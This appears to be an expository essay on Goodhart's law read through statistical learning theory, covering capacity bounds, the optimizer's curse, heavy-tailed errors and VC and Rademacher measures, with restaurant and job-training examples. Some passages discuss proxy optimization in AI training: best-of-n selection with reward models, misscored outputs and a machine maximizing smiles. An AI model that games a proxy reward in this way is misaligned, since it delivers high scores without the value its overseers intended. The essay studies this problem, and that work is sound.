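# Hypothesis-class capacity as a measure of optimization power in Goodhart arguments

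## The claim that a larger search widens the gap between proxy and value

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measurement becomes a worse guide once someone starts choosing things for their score on it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a reliable pattern in past data is liable to break down when policymakers use it "for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

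Neither wording quantifies how much pressure it takes to make the measure worse, or how much worse it gets. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when a rule fitted to past data keeps working on new data, suggests a way to do this. The number of options a search could have chosen, or a subtler measure of their variety (usually the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity for infinite sets), can be used to bound how far the winning score can overstate the winner's worth. Such a number is called *capacity*. Treating capacity as a measure of *optimization power*, meaning how strongly a search pushes on the score, requires a separate argument.

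An everyday case fixes the vocabulary. A visitor to an unfamiliar town picks a restaurant by its average star rating. The stars she would award a restaurant herself, averaged over many meals, are its *true value*, U. She cannot look that number up. The posted average is the *proxy*, Û, and she goes wherever Û is highest. The restaurants within her reach form the *option class*. The *gap* is the posted rating of the restaurant she picks minus its true value, and her *regret* is the true value of the best restaurant in the class minus that of the one she picked. Suppose the town looks like this:

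| Restaurant | Reach | Posted rating (Û) | True value (U) | Û − U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | on foot | 4.3 | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| B | on foot | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| C | on foot | 3.3 | 3.5 | −0.2 |
| D | by taxi | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| E | by taxi | 4.4 | 4.5 | −0.1 |

If she can only walk, she picks A, with a gap of 0.1 and no regret. If she can take a taxi, she picks D, whose few reviews all happen to date from its best week, and the gap rises to 1.2 and the regret to 0.9. The wider search leads her to a restaurant with a higher score but a worse dinner, even though she could have gone to the best restaurant in town.

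### Four variants, and the one that capacity fits

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In the *regressional* variant, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error. In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes toward unusual cases where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the *causal* variant, the chooser intervenes on the world and the intervention breaks the relationship. Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of someone who notices that height correlates with basketball skill and takes up basketball in order to grow. In the *adversarial* variant, another agent with different goals exploits the chooser's reliance on the proxy.

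Restaurant D is a regressional case, the variant that the capacity argument addresses most directly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of this variant, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. Each extra option adds another draw of the noise, so the largest draw tends to grow with the number of options. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact measure. Counting options works less well for the other variants. For example, a restaurant that learns how visitors choose and buys fifty fake reviews changes Û by an amount that is hard to estimate from the number of restaurants in town.

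### The supremum argument

The formal case for capacity rests on two lines. X is the option class, x̂ is the option in X with the highest proxy score, and x* is the option in X with the highest true value. The supremum of a quantity, written "sup", is its largest value over the class, or the ceiling it approaches if there is no largest value.

Gap: Û(x̂) − U(x̂) ≤ sup over X of [Û(x) − U(x)]

Regret: U(x*) − U(x̂) = [U(x*) − Û(x*)] + [Û(x*) − Û(x̂)] + [Û(x̂) − U(x̂)] ≤ 2 · sup over X of |Û(x) − U(x)|

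The gap line holds because x̂ is a member of X. In the regret line, the middle bracket cannot be positive, because nothing in the class has a higher proxy score than x̂, and each outer bracket is at most the largest error in the class. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, splits the error of a fitted predictor into the same three parts. For the visitor with a taxi, the largest error is 1.2, so her regret could have been at most twice that, or 2.4. Her actual regret was 0.9.

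Adding options can raise the right-hand sides but never lowers them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, proves the corresponding result for language model systems. If one class includes another, its largest available gap is at least as large, because the supremum still covers everything in the smaller class. The left-hand sides, however, can fall when options are added. If D had deserved its 4.8, the taxi would have brought the gap down to zero. Strictly, then, the claim that a larger search widens the gap applies only to the upper bound. Extending it to the gap that a particular search produces requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed.

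The ceiling can also be high without causing harm. If every rating in town were one star too high, the gap would be one star wherever the visitor ate, but her regret would be zero because the ranking would still be right. Wahi makes this point about a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant.

With enough reviews, the average for any one restaurant, fixed in advance, will be close to its long-run value. But the visitor uses the ratings to choose her restaurant, so she tends to choose one whose average is inaccurate. The suprema are small only if there are enough reviews to make the averages accurate for every restaurant in the class at once. *Uniform convergence* means that, with enough data, proxy and true value are close for all options simultaneously. According to *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), the main insight of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who founded the field, was that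 the worst case over everything the learner could choose determines whether picking the best performer on past data works in the long run. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), by Sterkenburg, calls uniform convergence a "wysiwyg" (what you see is what you get) guarantee and cites the theorem that links it to capacity, by which a class of yes/no rules has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

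The standard bounds on the error shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of data points, multiplied by a constant that grows with the capacity of the class. *A Case of Exponential Convergence Rates for SVM* (2022) repeats a standard complaint that this reasoning bounds the error of the one option the search chose by the worst error anywhere in the class. The resulting bound can be very loose. But for any class there is some distribution of data on which the rate cannot improve by more than a constant factor, so a better bound requires knowing something about the data as well as the class.

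But a small class can leave out better options. The visitor on foot had no regret relative to her three restaurants, but she could never have reached E. Learning theorists call the resulting loss *approximation error*. The best class size for a given amount of data balances this error against the error that comes from limited data.

### Overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law

All of this comes from the study of *overfitting*, where a model matches its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Accuracy on the training data is the proxy, and accuracy on new data is the true value. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein drew this correspondence explicitly in a 2022 essay, *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*. Early in training, proxy and goal improve together. Later the goal stalls while the proxy keeps improving, and after that the goal often gets worse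 in absolute terms, which he calls the strong version of Goodhart's law. He notes that overfitting in the strict sense means only that the proxy has become better than the goal, whereas the strong version means that U itself falls. The regret bound connects the gap to U, because the true value of the chosen option can fall below the best in the class by at most twice the largest error. A steep decline therefore needs large errors somewhere in the class.

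In Sohl-Dickstein's account, more capacity does not always make overfitting worse. He fits three models to the same ten data points. The model with 4 parameters has too little capacity to pass through the points, but it passes smoothly near them. The one with 10 parameters passes through them all but takes extreme values everywhere else. The one with 10,000 parameters also passes through them all and is smooth in between. He therefore lists both reducing capacity and greatly increasing it as remedies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who also treat overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, write that the field long regarded VC theory as having settled the problem, and that the success of very large neural networks has put its relevance in doubt. The supremum argument still holds because it is arithmetic, but the large model shows that a class can contain terrible options that the training procedure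 never picks.

The same link came up in a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *x is not about y is not about psychology*, which describes regularization (a penalty on complicated models) as machine learning's working defence against Goodhart's law. A commenter objected that the two are not analogous, because regularization works when simple patterns are the ones that carry over to new data, whereas Goodhart's law comes from people gaming a system, and simple rules may be easier to game. The reply was a more general argument that when someone maximizes a proxy over a small set of possibilities, a high score is good evidence of high value, but as the set grows, scores rise and at some point confidence in them starts to fall. In the reply's hiring example, an employer should expect more trouble the more widely it advertised the job.

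The reply states the capacity claim, that a larger search widens the gap between proxy and value, and then limits it. Hiring also goes worse when applicants know the criteria, or when the criteria are vague enough for applicants to choose their own evidence, though neither change adds applicants to the pool. The objector was right that something other than the size of the set matters, and the reply more or less concedes this.

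In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) bring the two literatures together in an argument about general-purpose AI. A developer's written objective already differs from what the developer wants. Because training data are finite, the model optimizes only an estimate of that objective, and Maier and colleagues count the estimation error as a second source of misspecification to which the same Goodhart reasoning applies. They conclude that AI development needs a limit on optimization, because nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. The limit could be stopping training early, which shortens the search but leaves the option class unchanged, or restricting what the model can represent, which shrinks the class.

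### Three meanings of optimization power

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. "Power" here could mean at least three things.

It could mean *availability*, how many options there are to choose from. This is what capacity measures.

A larger search could mean stronger *selection* among the same candidates. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the chooser sets a threshold and keeps only the states that score above it. Raising the threshold increases selection without changing the set of states being searched. Researchers often express selection in bits or as a KL divergence, which measures how far the search has moved a probability distribution from where it started.

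A larger search could also mean a more *capable* searcher, one that is better at finding high-scoring options and bringing them about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares a humanoid robot running an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, with a superintelligent robot maximizing an arbitrary reward, which may rearrange the world. In the paper's model, both have the same set of possible behaviours, but the capable agent knows how its environment works. The paper uses a separate parameter, optimization pressure, for how far the agent may depart from a harmless default. Yet it describes lowering that pressure as constraining capabilities, which shows how easily the two terms are confused.

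Capacity seems to be a good measure of optimization power when a search inspects every option and takes the top-scoring one, because the search then selects the best-scoring option available. When the class is too big to inspect, the option selected can differ from the best-scoring one available. Wahi gives a toy system with five possible outputs. One output has a true value of 0.10 but receives the full score of 1.00, and the system produces it once in 200 tries before any optimization. The class of all probability distributions over the five outputs therefore includes one with a gap of 0.9 between score and true value. One search draws n outputs and keeps the best-scoring. As n grows, average true value rises from about 0.31 to 0.68, then falls toward 0.10 as the search selects the misscored output more often, and the gap approaches 0.9. A second search is penalized for departing from the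 starting distribution. At the lightest penalty tested, its true value is 0.398 and its gap is a little over 0.5. Both searches use the same class, so the capacity of that class can't be used to distinguish these outcomes.

### Plans, policies and three tests

Much of the interest in Goodhart's law concerns systems that act over time, which choose among whole courses of action. The usual model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for what happens. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the agent's next action based on what it has observed so far. The *horizon* is the number of future steps that count.

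Option classes get large very quickly. If the visitor stays seven nights and can choose among twenty restaurants each night, there are 20⁷ fixed plans, or 1.28 billion. If she can also react to whether each earlier dinner was good or bad, a policy assigns a restaurant to each of 127 possible situations. That gives her 20¹²⁷ policies, a number with 166 digits, without making her any better at choosing restaurants.

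The shape of a policy class also matters, as well as its size. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the achievable behaviours in an MDP as a many-sided solid and follows an agent as it moves through the solid in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. Whether the true reward starts to fall when the agent reaches a face depends on the angle between the two rewards and the tilt of the face, which a count of policies does not measure.

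So a capacity measure has to earn the name of optimization power case by case, and three tests seem fair:

1. Does the measure rise when the search gets stronger, whether through more options, harder selection or a more capable searcher?
2. Does it predict the size of the gap? A true bound can still be useless. On a scale from one to five stars no gap can exceed 4, so a guarantee that the gap is below 6 is *vacuous*, weaker than what the visitor knew already.
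3. Can anyone compute it in advance, for plans and policies as well as for short lists? Wahi's "capacity measure" is the largest gap in the class itself, which would predict the worst case exactly, but calculating it requires the true value of every policy, and someone who had those would not need a proxy. The VC dimension and its relatives avoid this by leaving U out, and they can do so only where data keeps the proxy's errors in check.

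## Choosing the best-looking of N noisy options

The simplest search scores each of N options and takes the one with the top score. Best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a scoring program picks one, works this way. Suppose for now that all N options have the same true value, and that each score is that value plus an independent error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The gap between the chosen option's score and its true value is then the largest of the N errors, and its expected size depends only on N and σ.

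### The finite-class bound

Let εᵢ be the error of option i and M the largest error. For any positive number t,

exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(t·M)] ≤ Σ E[exp(t·εᵢ)] = N·exp(t²σ²/2)

Reading from the left, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). Then exp(t·M) is one of the N terms in the sum, and the other terms are positive. The final expression is the standard formula for a normal variable. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ. So:

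Expected gap ≤ σ√(2 ln N)

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives the density of the largest of N draws as N·F(v)^(N−1)·f(v), where f is the density of one draw and F(v) is the probability that one draw falls below v. Integrating v times this density gives the expected value of the largest draw, shown in the exact column below.

| N | Exact expected gap | Bound σ√(2 ln N) |
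|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ | 5.26σ |

The bound is 39% too high at ten options and 8% too high at a million, which is very tight for learning theory. Both columns grow slowly. Going from a thousand options to a million adds only 1.62σ to the exact value, and doubling the bound requires raising N to the fourth power.

The derivation doesn't require independent errors. It doesn't require equal true values either, because the chosen option's error can never exceed M. The bound also holds for any error whose exponential average doesn't exceed the normal formula, which includes every bounded error. For scores between 0 and 1, averaged over n independent cases, the bound on the expected gap becomes √(ln N/(2n)). Similarly, with probability at least 1 − δ, no option's average overstates its true value by more than √(ln(N/δ)/(2n)).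 This is the *finite-class bound*, the simplest case of uniform convergence, which uses ln N as the capacity and applies only to finite classes.

### How far more data helps

If the chooser measures each option n times and averages the results, the standard deviation of each error falls to σ/√n, and every figure in the table is divided by √n. Suppose diners' ratings of a restaurant have a standard deviation of one star. With 25 reviews per restaurant, the best-rated of ten equally good restaurants has a posted average about 0.31 stars too high, and the best-rated of a thousand is about 0.65 too high. With 100 reviews per restaurant, these errors fall to about 0.15 and 0.32 stars.

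A modest increase in measurements per option therefore offsets a large increase in the number of options. To keep the bound at or below some level g, the chooser needs n = 2σ²(ln N)/g² measurements of each option. Keeping it at or below half of σ takes 19 measurements per option with ten options and 111 per option with a million.

Every option is often scored on the same cases, as when a laboratory runs several models on one test set, so a lucky case for one model may be lucky for others. The √n rule still holds. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove that, for equally good options with normal errors, the inflation of the winner's total score grows in proportion to √n, so the inflation of its average score shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The second case adds 41% as much inflation to the total as the first,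 and the twenty-sixth adds less than 10%, whatever the number of options or the correlation between them.

### A wider gap with a better outcome

The usual illustration of the optimizer's curse is an executive who pays for a study of several investments, picks the one with the highest estimate and is disappointed. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that she should expect this even if every estimate is unbiased, and the proof needs neither normal errors nor equal options. With x̂ the chosen option and x* the truly best one,

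Û(x̂) − U(x̂) ≥ Û(x̂) − U(x*) ≥ Û(x*) − U(x*)

because U(x*) is at least U(x̂), and Û(x̂) is at least Û(x*). The right-hand side averages zero, since x* does not depend on the estimates. So the expected gap is never negative.

The executive can still gain from a larger search, even though the gap between score and true value grows. Suppose true values also vary across options, and that true values and errors each have a standard deviation of 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, and on average half of any high score is true value and half is error. With ten options, the pick's expected true value and expected gap are both about 1.09, whereas an option picked at random would have an expected true value of zero. With a thousand options, both figures roughly double, to about 2.29.

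Regret also rises, from about 0.45 to 0.95, because the longer list contains better options that she fails to find, but she still does better with the longer list. Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse "is not that the optimizer is making bad decisions", but that a naive estimate of the result will be too high. He and two colleagues had studied a version with many small decisions, where a planner chooses between two actions in each of several possible situations and then adds up the estimates to value the whole plan. A choice between two equal options has an expected gap of only 0.56σ, but the estimates are biased upward in every situation, so averaging does not remove the bias.

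The outcome gets worse only if a higher score stops indicating a higher value, which can happen when some estimates have larger errors than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on a website that explains AI alignment, describes five actions that each earn $10, with estimates off by a standard deviation of $2, and five that each lose $20, with estimates off by a standard deviation of $100. One of the losing actions gets the highest estimate about nine times in ten. Choosing the highest estimate among all ten therefore loses about $17 on average, while choosing among only the five good actions always earns $10. The wider search is worse even though N is only ten, and the number of options doesn't predict this because it doesn't reflect how much the errors differ.

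A selection rule with a smaller gap can also choose worse options. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, simulated a search for 1,000 real effects hidden among roughly 100,000 null ones. They compared taking the top 100 scores with a randomized rule that was more likely to select high scores. When the real effects were of moderate strength, the randomized rule had a much smaller gap but found fewer real effects.

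### How many options are there really?

Suppose a directory lists each of ten restaurants a hundred times, with the same reviews every time. N is now 1,000, but the gap is still 1.54σ. If the listings are instead near-copies, with a correlation of 0.99 between the errors of listings for the same restaurant, the 990 extra listings raise the gap to about 1.78σ, the same as for seventeen independent options.

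This suggests defining an *effective number of options* as the number of independent, equally good options that would produce the same expected gap. It is easy to calculate when every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. Each error is then the sum of a shared part, which shifts all scores equally and so cannot affect the choice, and a private part with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). Only the private part inflates the winner's score, so the gap is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent errors. For a thousand options, the effective number is between 50 and 60 at ρ = 0.5 and about four at ρ = 0.9.

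Smith and Winkler thought positive correlation was normal in practice. For example, several plans for developing an oil field may all rest on one estimate of how much oil is there. In a passage that Ben-Haim reprints, they consider two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the better-looking estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always agree, it is too high half the time, and its expected error is zero. Shared error does not lead the chooser to the wrong plan, but all the plans can still fail if the field holds much less oil than estimated.

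Differences in true value also reduce the gap, which is largest when all options are equal. Ten equal options have an expected gap of 1.54σ. If we add an eleventh that is better by 5σ, it wins almost every time and its error averages about zero. The expected gap drops to about 0.01σ, even though the class is larger and the bound slightly higher.

The effect is weaker when the differences are smaller. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and errors with a standard deviation of 1, but a mistake in the simulation made the published gaps shrink too fast. The figures below come from their 2007 correction.

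| Separation Δ | Expected gap as first published | Corrected expected gap | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |

Even when the chooser is right nearly three times in four, then, more than half of the original gap remains.

Russo and Zou offer a measure that picks up differences in value automatically. They replace ln N with the *mutual information* I between the scores and the choice, which measures how much the choice depends on the scores:

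|Expected gap| ≤ σ√(2I)

If the chooser always takes the top score, I equals the entropy of the choice, which measures how unpredictable the winner would be if someone collected the data again. When N options are equally good, each is equally likely to win, so the entropy is ln N, which gives the earlier bound. When one option usually wins, the entropy is close to zero. In their simulation of 1,000 options, one of which was better than the rest, both the entropy and the gap fell as its advantage grew from one standard deviation to four. Raising e to the power of the entropy converts it to a number of options, which is a second kind of effective number.

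The two kinds can differ widely. With a thousand equal options and a correlation of 0.9 between them, each option still has the same chance of winning, so the entropy is ln 1,000 and the bound is 3.72σ. The actual gap is only 1.02σ. Entropy accounts for options that have no chance of winning, but not for how similar the remaining options are to one another.

Information reflects how hard the chooser selects, which a count of options cannot. If she picks at random from the top m of N scores, Russo and Zou's bound becomes σ√(2 ln(N/m)). Picking from the top 100 of 1,000 options, instead of taking the single best, therefore lowers the bound from 3.72σ to 2.15σ, even though the number of options stays the same. If she chooses on one set of data and then scores her choice on a fresh set, the information and the expected gap are both zero. A measure of optimization power should rise when the search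 gets stronger, and by that test information is a better candidate than ln N. However, it is harder to know in advance because it depends on the true values. For a more complicated selection procedure, Russo and Zou had to estimate it by resampling the data.

### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to distrust high estimates by the right amount. Before looking at the scores, the chooser writes down a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values, and then uses Bayes' rule to combine it with each score. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the error has standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

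m + (Û − m) · τ²/(τ² + σ²)

She picks the option with the highest corrected estimate. Each corrected estimate is calculated as the average true value of an option given everything she has seen, and picking the largest gives her no new information. If the prior and the error sizes are right, the expected gap between the chosen option's corrected estimate and its true value is therefore zero.

In the earlier example, where values and errors both had a standard deviation of 1, the correction halves every score, so the chooser still picks the same option. The top score among a thousand options averages about 4.58, and the corrected figure is 2.29, which is the value she can expect to get. When the errors differ in size, the correction can also change the choice. A comment on Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten labeled boxes of gold coins. One label reads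 50 and is exact. The other nine boxes each contain 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The highest of those labels reads 60, so someone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

A chooser who expects about 45 coins in a box, give or take 5, corrects the estimate of 60 to about 49 and rightly takes the exact box. If her prior is 45 give or take 10, she corrects it only to 54 and takes the wrong box. Several other readers of Muehlhauser's piece asked where the prior should come from. There may be no good answer for boxes someone has just filled, but an organisation that has made hundreds of similar decisions could estimate the prior's mean m and standard deviation τ from how those turned out.

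Arbital's deeper objection is that the correction assumes the prior and the error sizes are correct, and a search over a very wide space will tend to find whatever flaws they contain. For example, suppose true values and errors still have a standard deviation of 1, except that one option in a hundred has an error with a standard deviation of 5. The chooser does not know this and keeps halving every score. With ten options, she rarely encounters a high-variance one, and her pick has an average true value of about 1.1. With a thousand options, about ten are high-variance, and one of them wins nearly nine times in ten. Her corrected estimate is then about 4.0 and the true value about 0.6, so the longer list leaves her worse off even with the correction.

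If she knew which options had the larger errors, she could discount them properly and do better with the long list than with the short one. So the objection shows only that Bayesian correction must be more accurate as the search gets larger, not that it fails in general. Misjudging the error of one option in a hundred will rarely affect her choice from a list of ten, but it can determine her choice from a list of a thousand.

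### Errors with heavy tails

Options that are occasionally very wrong are a mild form of a more general problem. Everything up to the finite-class bound relied on large errors being extremely rare. If N stays at 1,000 and the standard deviation stays at σ, the expected gap for equal options still depends on the shape of the error distribution. Normal errors give a gap of 3.24σ. Double-exponential errors, whose probability falls by a constant factor for each additional σ, give about 4.8σ. Errors from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, where the chance of an error larger than x falls only as 1/x³, give about 8σ.

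The difference widens as the list grows. At a million options, the normal gap is 4.86σ and the t-distributed gap is about 80σ, so two searches with the same N and σ can have gaps that differ by a factor of more than sixteen. The derivation fails for t-distributed errors because the average of exp(t·ε) is infinite, so no multiple of √(ln N) can bound the gap.

What happens to the true value depends on which tail is heavier. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical appendix posted online, models hard optimization as keeping only options whose score exceeds a threshold, and then raising the threshold without limit. The score is the true value plus an error independent of it. There are two results:

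- *Heavy-tailed error.* Suppose the error is subexponential, which roughly means that its tail is heavier than any exponential (power laws and log-normal distributions qualify), and the tail of the true value is lighter by more than a linear factor. If the average true value is finite, the expected true value of the selected options returns to the average over all options. Selection ends up achieving nothing.
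- *Light-tailed error.* Suppose the tail of the error falls off faster than every exponential, as a normal tail does, and does so without sudden jumps. If true values have a finite average and no upper limit, the expected true value of the selected options rises without limit.

The reason is that the most likely way to reach a very high score depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal values and errors, each further increase in either one is much less likely than the last, so a very high score most likely combines a high value with a large error. With a heavy-tailed error, one enormous error is far more likely than a large error together with a large value. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply this distinction to language model training, and found that the reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

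These results hold in the limit, and N may have to be very large before they apply. Suppose true values are standard normal and scores are exact, except that one option in a thousand, chosen at random, has 10 added to its score. The error is bounded, so its tail is as light as possible.

| N | Average true value of the pick | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 | 6.3 |
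| 10,000 | 1.50 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.24 | 10.0 |

As the number of options grows, true value rises, falls by two fifths, and then recovers once there are enough inflated options that the chooser is picking the best among them. The theorem correctly describes the bottom of the table, but a chooser with a thousand options would have done much better by looking at only a hundred.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang reached similar conclusions by asking whether score and value remain correlated among the selected options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) restates these results, which also assume independent errors. If the true value is heavy-tailed and the error light-tailed, Goodhart's law doesn't apply. If both are heavy-tailed, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the value is light-tailed and the error heavy-tailed, the score stops being informative,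 and the effect worsens as the error's tail gets heavier. If both are light-tailed, the correlation among the selected options vanishes while their true value keeps rising, a case that Majka and El-Mhamdi call "benign".

### When errors depend on the true value

The most doubtful assumption is independence. It is reasonable for a noisy instrument or a restaurant with few reviews, but not for the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, where the proxy may be unrelated or even opposed to the goal in unusual cases.

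Independence also guarantees that selecting for a high score never gives a worse expected outcome than picking at random, as *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves. Without independence, selection can do worse than random even if the scores are unbiased at every level of true value.

Light tails don't give much protection either. Suppose true values are standard normal, options with values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other scores are exact. A score of 10 is then far more likely to come from a mediocre option with a lucky error than from an option whose true value is 10. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of the selected options approaches 1. If every option had the larger error, the scores would be less accurate overall, but the expected true value of the selected options would keep rising, staying at a fifth of their average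 score.

If value and error are jointly normal, dependence between them causes much less trouble. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when the value has variance a, the error has a smaller variance b and their covariance is c, the expected true value given a score above a high threshold m is close to m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which rises with m. The fixed slope is reassuring because the relation between score and value in ordinary cases also holds in extreme ones. If the slope were negative, anyone with a modest amount of past data would see it and drop the proxy.

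In the other example, which has no such warning, the true value follows an exponential distribution, and low-value options tend to have the largest errors. As the threshold m rises, expected true value falls towards zero, the lowest possible value, in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b is now larger for thinner error tails. Thinner tails therefore make expected true value fall faster, the reverse of the pattern when error and value are independent. Predicting how selection affects true value requires some knowledge of which options have the large errors, as well as the tail of the error distribution.

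Arbital's example of a proxy that fails this way is smiles, which a machine maximizes as a stand-in for happiness. Among human faces, smiles are decent evidence of happiness. A search wide enough to include microscopic smiley faces will find options with vastly more smiles and no happiness. Measuring the proxy's errors on any number of human faces would give no reason to expect this failure.

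## Choosing a decision rule from past records

The finite-class bound depends on the number of options, and many searches have infinitely many. Suppose an employment agency has run a randomized trial of a training programme. A fair coin decided whether each of 1,000 applicants got a place. The agency later recorded which applicants had found work, and half of the 1,000 had. It also knows each applicant's *covariates*, such as age, schooling and past earnings. The agency wants a rule that uses only the covariates to decide which future applicants to train. It will adopt whichever rule does best on the 1,000 records.

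Even the simple class of rules "train everyone who earned less than c last year" contains one rule for every value of c, which makes both N and σ√(2 ln N) infinite.

To score a rule, the agency first gives each record a sign, zᵢ. The sign is +1 if the record counts in favour of training, because the applicant trained and found work or went without training and found none. Otherwise it is −1. The rule's answer, h(xᵢ), is +1 for a place and −1 for no place. The proxy is the share of records on which the two signs agree, minus the share on which they differ:

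Û(h) = (1/n) Σ zᵢ·h(xᵢ)

The true value U is the average of this score over endless repetitions of the trial. It equals twice the difference between the employment rate under the rule and the rate if the agency kept tossing coins, so a U of 0.10 means five more people in work for every hundred applicants.

### Counting answers instead of rules

Two cut-offs that fall between the same two applicants' earnings give the same answer on every record, so they get the same score. If no two applicants earned the same amount, the infinitely many cut-offs produce only 1,001 patterns of answers: train nobody, train the lowest earner, train the lowest two, and so on up to everyone.

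A class *shatters* a set of records if it can produce every possible pattern of answers on them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. One-way cut-offs shatter any single record, since c can fall on either side of it. Their VC dimension is only 1, because no cut-off includes the higher earner of two and leaves out the lower one. It rises to 2 if the agency may also train everyone *above* a cut-off. *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan, 2016) uses the example of a school scholarship that depends on grades. A linear rule trains everyone whose weighted sum of covariates passes a cut-off. With ten covariates, the class of linear rules has a VC dimension of 11.

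The *Sauer bound* turns the dimension into a count. On n records, a class with VC dimension d (no larger than n) produces at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)^d

patterns, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k records out of n. The proof rests on a counting fact: a collection of patterns always shatters at least as many subsets of the records as it has patterns, if the empty subset counts as one of them. A class with dimension d shatters no subset larger than d, so it can't have more patterns than there are subsets of size d or less. For one-way cut-offs the sum is 1 + 1,000, exactly the number above. For linear rules in ten variables, (en/d)^d is about 2 × 10²⁶. That is a lot of patterns, but 1,000 yes/no answers allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

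The dimension can also stay the same as the number of possible decisions grows. *Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules on Networked Populations* (2026) uses the *Natarajan dimension*, which extends the VC dimension to choices among more than two treatments. For a fixed number of covariates, the paper's bound on this dimension does not depend on how many people the planner has to assign, although each additional person increases the number of possible assignments.

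### The score a class can reach on noise

The number of patterns can't simply take the place of N in the finite-class bound. Rules that agree on all the records share a proxy score, but they may disagree about future applicants, and then their true values can differ. Learning theorists get round this with a second measure of capacity. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be fair coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, that have nothing to do with the records. The *Rademacher complexity* of the class on these records is

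R = E[ sup over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ·h(xᵢ) ]

where the average is over the coin flips. It has the same form as the proxy, with coin flips in place of the signs zᵢ. So R is the winning score that the search should expect when the data contain nothing to find.

This reading is literally true in the agency's case if the programme does not change any applicant's outcome. Then zᵢ depends on the trial's coin flip and is itself a fair coin flip, unrelated to age or earnings. The winner's expected score is R. Every rule has a true value of zero, so the expected gap is also R.

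For programmes that do something, *symmetrization* ties the expected gap to R in three steps:

1. Imagine a second trial with 1,000 new applicants from the same population, and let Û′ be the score on its records. U(h) is the average of Û′(h), and the largest of several averages never exceeds the average of the largest. So the expected supremum of Û − U is at most the expected supremum of Û − Û′.
2. Applicant i in the real trial and applicant i in the imaginary one come from the same population, so swapping them leaves all the probabilities as they were. A swap only reverses the sign of the i-th term in Û − Û′. The agency could therefore toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap, which puts a σᵢ in front of each term.
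3. Split the result into a sum over real records and a sum over imaginary ones. A fair coin multiplied by a fixed sign is still a fair coin, so each sum has an expected supremum equal to R, averaged over possible samples.

The result is:

Expected gap ≤ 2·E[R]

Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan write out the same inequality for treatment rules with outcomes of any bounded size. Its advantage is that the true values have dropped out. With the records fixed, the supremum in R depends on the rules only through their answers, so there are finitely many things to count after all. Each pattern's average agreement with the coin flips is a bounded error with a standard deviation of 1/√n, and the finite-class bound gives

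R ≤ √(2 ln(patterns)/n)

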